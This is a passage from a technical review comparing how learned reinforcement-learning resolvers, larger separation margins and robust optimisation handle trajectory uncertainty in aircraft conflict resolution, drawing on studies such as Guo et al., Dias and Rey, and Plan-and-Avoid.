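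The 2019 results don't show whether it did so. Success fell as σ rose, but that would happen with or without the input, because the manoeuvres became less accurate. Pham and colleagues did not train a network without σ for comparison. Their example manoeuvres show how the choice changes with the number of aircraft, but not how it changes with the uncertainty level.

There is one indirect sign that the network used σ. Its second network usually overestimated the reward of a manoeuvre, but Pham and colleagues found that uncertainty had little effect on this overestimation. Without using σ, the network should have overestimated more as the noise increased, because it would predict the same reward while the actual reward fell. However, the comparison covers only uncertainty levels up to 5 per cent, and a better estimate of the reward does not necessarily lead to a better manoeuvre.

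An ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system to measure its effect, would show whether giving the network σ helps. Researchers would train one network with the correct σ and another with a constant in its place, both on the same mixture of noise levels. They could also give the first network a false σ after training. If it chose the same manoeuvre whether σ was set to 0 or 10 per cent, the input would have no effect on its choice.

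*Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2024) describes a resolver that receives intent instead of an uncertainty level. It separates air taxis above New York by changing speed or altitude every 4 seconds. Its input includes the next five waypoints of the ownship and of each intruder, without probabilities, so the waypoints are presented as certain.

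The tests also included surveillance errors, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 degrees in latitude and longitude (about 11 metres from north to south) and 100 feet in altitude. The altitude error is substantial, since the corridors are 300 feet apart and a near mid-air collision requires a vertical distance of less than 100 feet. The agent receives no information about the size of these errors. Even so, it had fewer near mid-air collisions with them than an older resolver, D2MAV-A, had with perfect surveillance. This compares two learning algorithms, so it does not show how much the agent would improve if it received a description of the noise.

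Brittain and colleagues also varied the share of aircraft that used the resolver, while the others kept their original speed and altitude. The new method was safer than D2MAV-A when more than 75 per cent of the aircraft used the resolver, and less safe otherwise. The input does not include whether an intruder will cooperate. Adding the probability of cooperation might help.

None of the learned resolvers from 2025 and 2026 discussed so far appears to take covariances, ensemble forecasts or intent probabilities as inputs, although others may.

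### Uncertainty about the network's own policy

The uncertainty discussed so far is about the world, but a network's policy is also uncertain, because training on other encounters might have produced different decisions. Guo and colleagues call uncertainty about the world *state uncertainty*, which they define as noise in the observations. They call uncertainty about the policy *model uncertainty*, which more training data can reduce. For example, a network that has never trained on a junction of several routes can improve by training on one. But if one aircraft in five turns at a certain point, more training won't show whether the next one will turn.

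Guo and colleagues developed a safety module that addresses both without retraining the network. They added it to D2MAV-A, which controls airliners on fixed routes in BlueSky. Every 12 seconds, each aircraft slows down, speeds up or keeps its speed. The required separation is 3 NM.

To handle state uncertainty, the module makes five copies of the input. It scales every number to between 0 and 1, adds a random error between −0.1 and 0.1 to each, and clips the results to the 0–1 range. The network chooses an action for each copy, and the module selects the action chosen most often.

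The part of the module that handles model uncertainty uses *Monte Carlo dropout*. It runs the network five times on the same input, each time switching off units at random with a probability of 0.2, to imitate five slightly different networks. The module then picks the final action at random, weighted by how often each action was chosen, so an action chosen in three of the five runs has a 60 per cent chance.

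When both parts are used together, the module runs the network five times on each of the five disturbed copies. It draws one action for each copy and takes a majority vote over the five actions.

The network trained on one layout of routes, A. Guo and colleagues then tested it on three more complicated layouts without further training. Each aircraft left the simulation when it reached the edge of the sector or lost separation. The score is the number of aircraft that got through without a loss, averaged over 50 simulations:

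| Layout | No module | Disturbed copies only | Dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

The highest score is exactly 30.00, which suggests that each simulation had 30 aircraft. If so, an average of 5.4 aircraft lost separation on layout B without the module and 1.4 with the disturbed copies.

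Each part helped on every layout, but using both never gave the best result. On layouts C and D, the combination did slightly worse than either part alone. Guo and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied between simulations, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The combined module helped most in dense traffic. When aircraft entered each route every 2.6 to 3 minutes, instead of every 3 to 6 as in training, the module raised the score on layout C from 18.80 to 29.20 and added between 3.5 and 3.8 aircraft on B and D. With 6 to 10 minutes between aircraft, the gains were 2.0 on C and less than 0.7 on B and D. On B, the network without the module performed poorly in dense traffic but had little room to improve in light traffic.

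These are large improvements for a method that needs no training, but they come from tests on unfamiliar routes and traffic densities. Guo and colleagues describe no wind, sensor noise or unannounced turns in the test traffic, and the only false observations they describe are those the module creates. They also give no result for layout A, so the experiment doesn't show whether the module makes the network perform worse in familiar traffic.

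Voting itself may explain part of the benefit. If the original resolver draws its actions at random from the probabilities its network produces, a majority vote removes some of the unlikely choices. Comparing votes on five disturbed copies of the input with votes on five identical copies would show how much the disturbances add.

### Why the votes are not a forecast

The disturbed copies measure how sensitive the network's decision is to errors of a fixed size that does not depend on the sensor. If the scaled heading covers the full 360 degrees, an error of 0.1 is 36 degrees, far more than any working receiver would produce. Each input also receives its own error, so a copy may shift an intruder's position 5 NM closer while increasing the separate input for its distance.

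Dropout measures how much the decision varies when parts of the network are missing. It does not predict the intruder's path. In the earlier example, before the intruder reaches the turning point, all 25 runs could agree on keeping the present speed even though there is a 20 per cent chance that the intruder will turn. The runs may also disagree in a simple encounter only because the network has little training in that situation.

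A majority vote can lead to a poor decision even if the copies represent the real uncertainty correctly, because it counts how often each action is best without considering how serious a mistake would be. Suppose the intruder continues in four of five copies and turns in the fifth. Holding course gets four votes and the 30-degree turn gets one, so the vote selects holding course, which has an expected penalty of 18 points. ACAS X would average the penalties and select the 10-degree turn, which has an expected penalty of 8.

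### When the probabilities are wrong

A forecast is *calibrated* if events happen as often as it predicts. Of all the intruders with a predicted 20 per cent chance of turning, about one in five should turn. If the forecast is wrong, a resolver may be worse off than if it had used a fixed average. The three options from the earlier example give these average costs:

| Predicted probability of a turn | Chosen action | Cost if 2% really turn | Cost if 20% really turn |
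|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | hold course | 1.8 | 18 |
| 20% | turn 10° away | 2.6 | 8 |
| 60% | turn 30° away | 8.0 | 8.4 |

Underestimating the probability of a turn does more harm in a single encounter than overestimating it. But if turns are rare, overestimating it causes the ownship to make an unnecessary detour in almost every encounter.

Probabilities can become miscalibrated even when each measurement is as accurate as expected, because the belief update assumed that measurement errors were independent. Suppose the intruder flies straight ahead but the sensor always shows a heading change of 2 degrees. After three measurements, the calculated probability of a turn is 97 per cent. After five, it falls to 16 per cent because a real turn would have produced a larger change by then, but the ownship may already have started its manoeuvre. According to Katz and colleagues, errors that persist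 over time do occur in the bearing measurements that collision avoidance systems derive from transponder replies.

Researchers can check a covariance by comparing it with actual errors. If e is the horizontal position error and Σ its stated covariance, the average of eᵀΣ⁻¹e over many observations should be 2. If the stated standard deviation is 5 metres in each direction but the actual one is 15 metres, the average is 18. The check has to include faulty and deliberately falsified signals, because a receiver may report high accuracy for a position that is completely wrong.

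Miscalibration affects a learned resolver differently from ACAS X. ACAS X multiplies each probability by a value, so a probability that is half as large as it should be halves the weight of that state. A network that receives the probability as an input learns what usually happens at each value, so if the forecast is 10 per cent whenever the true figure is 20, the network can learn to respond as it should to 20. This correction can fail if the relationship changes after training, for example because the simulator supplied perfect probabilities and the real forecast is overconfident.

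The most dangerous miscalibration is assigning zero probability to something that can happen. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the second aircraft. Kochenderfer and colleagues trace the failure to reverse to a deterministic model of how pilots respond, and believe that a reversal would have prevented the collision. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer) replaced such a model with probabilistic ones, which made the collision avoidance logic more robust.

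A belief update multiplies the prior probability, so no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Even a very small prior probability avoids this. If the forecast probability that the intruder in the example would turn had been 0.1 per cent instead of 20, the same three heading measurements would have raised it to 3.6 per cent, just enough to make the 10-degree turn the best action.

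## Larger margins and robust optimisation as a comparison

A resolver can learn to leave room for errors by training with simulated ones. A simpler method is to train it without simulated errors but require a larger separation, for example 7 NM instead of 5 NM. If this works equally well, the agent trained with simulated errors has learned only to keep a greater distance.

In the one-shot model described earlier, the resolver chooses only a planned distance, so all it can learn from error is to plan a larger one. Training with a 5-metre error has the same result as training in error-free traffic with a minimum of 65 metres instead of 50. A resolver with more freedom could also learn to act earlier, to correct errors as they appear, or to leave a wide margin only where it is useful. For example, a speed error hardly changes the miss distance between aircraft flying in opposite directions,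 so these encounters need little extra margin for it, but a larger minimum adds the same margin to every encounter.

### A control experiment with a larger minimum

To separate these effects, researchers would train one group of networks with uncertainty and the normal separation minimum, and others without uncertainty but with various larger minimums. They would then test all the networks in the same uncertain traffic, counting a loss of separation only if aircraft came closer than the normal minimum. The larger minimum has to apply to the inputs as well as the reward. Otherwise, a conflict flag set at 5 NM would mark an intruder predicted to pass at 6 NM as harmless.

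In the earlier four-cell example, training in wind reduced losses of separation from 2.0 to 0.8 per episode. The control experiment might add these invented results:

| Training traffic | Minimum in training | Extra distance flown | Losses per episode in wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5 NM | 1% | 2.0 |
| Exact | 6 NM | 2% | 1.3 |
| Exact | 7 NM | 3% | 0.9 |
| Exact | 8 NM | 5% | 0.7 |
| With wind | 5 NM | 3% | 0.8 |

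The fair comparison is between the two networks whose aircraft fly 3 per cent farther. Greater distance alone explains 1.1 of the 1.2 losses of separation that training in wind removed. The network trained with an 8 NM minimum has the fewest losses, but only because its aircraft take longer detours. If the resolvers mostly change speed, it is fairer to compare networks at equal delay.

None of the studies of learned resolvers discussed so far describes this control, although other studies may have run it. Fremond and colleagues don't mention a network with a larger separation minimum in their abstract, so some of their threefold reduction in critical violations could come from keeping aircraft farther apart.

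*Obstacle Avoidance for UAS in Continuous Action Space Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses larger minimum distances with a learned resolver, for a drone flying at 20 metres per second. The minimum distance to an obstacle is zero when the drone moves exactly as commanded. With position uncertainty, it is 75 metres for fixed obstacles and 150 metres for moving ones. Because the uncertainty and the minimum distance change at the same time, these cases don't show the separate effect of each.

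The closest comparison is between methods that do not learn. Fazlur Rahman and colleagues simulated pairs of drones with position errors from the 30-metre accuracy class and a required separation of 50 metres. MVP prevented a loss of separation in 98.5 per cent of conflicts, and the better of two Velocity Obstacle versions did so in 98.3 per cent. The gap was widest when the drones' courses differed by a small angle, where MVP also made larger speed changes. MVP might therefore be safer only because it manoeuvres more. To investigate this, Fazlur Rahman and colleagues scaled the Velocity Obstacle method to make larger speed changes. The control for a learned resolver follows the same reasoning.

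### The margin for a bounded speed error

Suppose the error in the relative velocity never exceeds e. After a time T, it has displaced the intruder by at most eT. If nobody corrects the plan, the planned miss distance therefore has to be about

R + eT

The exact requirement is this distance divided by √(1 − e²/v²), because the error also shifts the time of closest approach. The correction is negligible when aircraft cross at right angles, but in a slow overtake at a relative speed of 40 knots, an error of 20 knots raises the requirement by 15 per cent.

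For a 5 NM minimum and a relative velocity error of up to 20 knots, the approximate formula gives:

| Look-ahead time | Margin | Planned distance | Protected area compared with 5 NM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.7 NM | 5.7 NM | 1.3 times |
| 5 minutes | 1.7 NM | 6.7 NM | 1.8 times |
| 10 minutes | 3.3 NM | 8.3 NM | 2.8 times |
| 20 minutes | 6.7 NM | 11.7 NM | 5.4 times |
| 30 minutes | 10 NM | 15 NM | 9 times |

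Larger margins use up the available airspace sooner for drones. With a 50-metre separation minimum and a prediction error that grows by 1 metre per second, planning five minutes ahead increases the protected radius from 50 to 350 metres, which makes the protected area 49 times as large.

A larger separation minimum also creates more conflicts. Each aircraft sweeps out a corridor twice as wide as the minimum, so in randomly distributed traffic the number of conflicts grows roughly in proportion to the minimum. Planning 30 minutes ahead with a minimum of 15 NM instead of 5 NM would roughly triple the number of conflicts and leave less free space for each manoeuvre.

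The formula assumes that the error points in the worst direction and that nobody corrects it. For a 40-knot error and a 10-minute look-ahead, it gives a margin of 6.7 NM, more than twice the 3 NM that Consiglio and colleagues estimated. Their estimate is probably lower because few encounters have the worst geometry and their software could replan.

A step-by-step resolver needs a margin only for the time after its last effective correction. If it has accurate measurements and can still correct its course two minutes before CPA, a margin of 0.7 NM covers a 20-knot error. A network trained with uncertainty could learn a margin that shrinks as CPA approaches, so a fixed larger minimum may be too weak a control. A stricter control would be a network trained in exact traffic but penalised for any predicted miss distance below R + eT.

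### Robust optimisation

*Robust optimisation* looks for the best plan that works for every error in a chosen set. Dias and Rey (2020), in *Robust aircraft conflict resolution under trajectory prediction uncertainty*, apply it to aircraft flying at the same level. Each aircraft can turn by up to 30 degrees and fly up to 6 per cent slower or 3 per cent faster. The program minimises the total deviation, which is the sum over all aircraft of

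(1 − w)(1 − q)² + wθ²

Here q is the new speed divided by the original speed, θ is the heading change, and w sets the relative weight of turns and speed changes. For each pair, the program also chooses on which side the aircraft pass each other. Once it has made that choice, the separation requirement becomes a linear condition on their velocities:

A(v₁ₓ − v₂ₓ) + B(v₁ᵧ − v₂ᵧ) ≤ 0

The numbers A and B depend on the starting positions and the required separation. Dias and Rey allow each velocity component to differ from its planned value by up to a fraction ε, so the possible velocities of an aircraft form a rectangular box. If ε is 5 per cent, an aircraft planned to fly at 500 knots along one axis can fly up to 25 knots faster or slower.

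The condition contains four uncertain components, two for each aircraft. To protect against every combination, the program adds the worst value of each error:

A(v₁ₓ − v₂ₓ) + B(v₁ᵧ − v₂ᵧ) + ε(|Av₁ₓ| + |Av₂ₓ| + |Bv₁ᵧ| + |Bv₂ᵧ|) ≤ 0

Any plan that meets this condition keeps the pair separated for every velocity in the two boxes. A parameter Γ, from a method by Bertsimas and Sim (2004), sets how many of the four errors can take their worst value at the same time. Setting Γ to 0 gives no protection, and only Γ = 4 covers the whole set.

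### The cost of protection

Dias and Rey tested the method on aircraft that start on a circle of 200 NM radius and fly roughly towards its centre at 486 to 594 knots. They generated 100 random scenarios for each number of aircraft. With full protection, the following numbers of scenarios had no solution:

| Maximum velocity error | 10 aircraft | 20 aircraft | 30 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
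| 2.5% | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 5% | 1 | 93 | 100 |
| 7.5% | 9 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 26 | 100 | 100 |

The margin formula helps explain these failures. An aircraft flying at 500 knots takes 24 minutes to reach the centre, and a 25-knot error displaces it by 10 NM in that time. The plan has to allow for this displacement from the start because it includes no later correction. Dias and Rey found that scenarios without a solution tended to have many conflicts and little distance between the original paths.

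Protecting against error also made the manoeuvres larger. With 10 aircraft, the average total deviation rose about 240-fold, from 0.00022 without error to 0.053 with a 5 per cent error. Since the formula squares each deviation, the typical manoeuvre became about 15 times as large. If turns and speed changes had equal weight and the aircraft only turned, the typical turn would grow from about 0.4 to 6 degrees. A 6-degree turn is acceptable in practice, but the increase is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that errors of about 5 per cent do not significantly affect the objective.

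The results also contain inconsistencies. For 20 aircraft and a 5 per cent error, one table lists 93 scenarios without a solution and another lists 67, apparently with the same settings. In tests where all aircraft fly exactly towards the centre, the total deviations for a 5 per cent error in one table match those for 2.5 per cent in another. The exact error at which solutions disappear is therefore uncertain, although the general trend is clear.

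Two details also raise doubts about how much protection the program provided. The printed version of the robust condition omits A and B from the worst-case terms, though this may be a misprint. In the random scenarios that Dias and Rey examined individually, the planned closest approaches stayed near 5 NM as Γ increased, although the margin formula suggests many pairs would need several miles more. Simulating the plans with velocities drawn from the boxes would show whether the guarantee holds.

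### What the guarantee covers

A correctly implemented guarantee does not depend on probabilities. It also covers errors that vary over time, because an aircraft's position depends on its average velocity since the start, and the average of velocities inside a box is also inside the box. The guarantee still holds if a gust briefly exceeds the limit, as long as the average stays within it.

However, the set depends on the orientation of the map. The model expresses each error as a percentage of a velocity component. An aircraft flying due north has no east component, so it has no sideways error in the model. If it flew north-east, it would have an error in both components. An unexpected crosswind could therefore push a northbound aircraft outside the set.

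The guarantee also assumes that the starting positions are exact, that all aircraft begin their manoeuvres together, and that they change speed and heading instantly. It does not cover their return to their original routes, which could cause new conflicts.

If the real error lies outside the set, the guarantee no longer applies, but the margin still helps. Suppose a plan allows for an error of 20 knots over 10 minutes and the aircraft are due to pass 8.3 NM apart. With an error of 24 knots, they would pass 4.3 NM apart. An unannounced turn reduces the separation much faster. The intruder that turns 30 degrees from a parallel track closes at 225 knots, so it uses up the 3.3 NM margin in 53 seconds. To cover that turn for 10 minutes, the plan would need a margin of 37.5 NM.

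### The Plan-and-Avoid planner

*Plan-and-Avoid*, from August 2026, describes a planner for traffic around an aircraft with priority, such as one gliding to an emergency landing. The planner preserves that aircraft's path and changes the other flights, which it can delay before take-off, assign a new speed or altitude, send on a longer route or divert to a holding point.

To allow for position uncertainty, the planner adds an error bound for each aircraft to the required separation R. If the bounds are E₁ and E₂, the estimated distance between the aircraft has to exceed

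R + E₁ + E₂

If the position errors exceed their bounds with probabilities of at most p₁ and p₂, the true distance falls below R with a probability of at most p₁ + p₂. This holds for any error distribution, even if the two errors are related, but it applies only to a single moment. If each bound holds 95 per cent of the time, the result guarantees only that the probability of the distance falling below R is at most 10 per cent.

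In the tests, the horizontal bound was 0.05 NM for the priority aircraft and 0.3 or 1 NM for the others. These bounds do not grow with look-ahead time. An intruder that flies 10 knots faster than announced exceeds the 0.3 NM bound after 108 seconds and the 1 NM bound after six minutes. On average, the planner's instructions started 264 seconds before the predicted conflict.

The planner treats speed errors of the priority aircraft differently. It plans for a ground speed of 90 knots but checks every position the aircraft could reach at speeds between 85 and 95 knots. After ten minutes, these positions extend up to 33 seconds of flight ahead of or behind the planned one.

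The tests combined recorded traffic around Washington, D.C., with more than 900 simulated engine failures. The planner found a solution for all 575 conflicts, and the slowest response took 5.7 seconds, including one second for communication. In 93.5 per cent of cases, the instructions started at least 35 seconds before the predicted conflict.

These solutions kept the predicted paths apart, but they relied on knowing where every intruder would be. *Plan-and-Avoid* does not support aircraft that do not share their intent, and it leaves unexpected changes of intent to a separate detect-and-avoid system.

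### Guarantees, computing time and dense traffic

Both planners specify conditions under which separation is guaranteed or a violation is unlikely. A learned resolver usually comes with a measured success rate, such as the 95 per cent or more reported under low uncertainty in *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Path Stretch Vector Resolution in Dense Traffic*. Such a rate can reflect errors that nobody knows how to bound, but it does not show which encounters will fail. *Plan-and-Avoid* argues that learned methods would need training on a wide range of encounters and would be hard to certify.

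Learned resolvers do most of their computing during training, so they can respond quickly in flight. In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020), each aircraft can choose a new action every 12 seconds, which was often enough to prevent loss of separation in its simulations. Dias and Rey's optimisation program took less than a second for 10 aircraft. For 20 aircraft with a 5 per cent error, it took about 200 seconds on average in the scenarios it could solve, compared with 0.24 seconds without error. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers 28 NM in 200 seconds, so the program would have to plan from predicted positions.

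Optimisation can be faster than this. The Plan-and-Avoid planner handles one intruder at a time and accepts a good solution instead of searching for the best one. Its traffic was also lighter, with at most 17 aircraft in the air at once during the selected period.

In dense traffic, the robust method often finds no plan, whereas a learned resolver always produces an action, even if no action is safe. Finding no plan is a useful warning that the traffic leaves too little room for the assumed errors. The aircraft may still stay separated if they can correct their courses later.

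A fair comparison would let the robust method replan too, with a shorter look-ahead and therefore a smaller margin. Dias and Rey have published their scenarios, so researchers could run both types of resolver in the same traffic, with the same velocity errors, and compare losses of separation when both add the same distance to flights.
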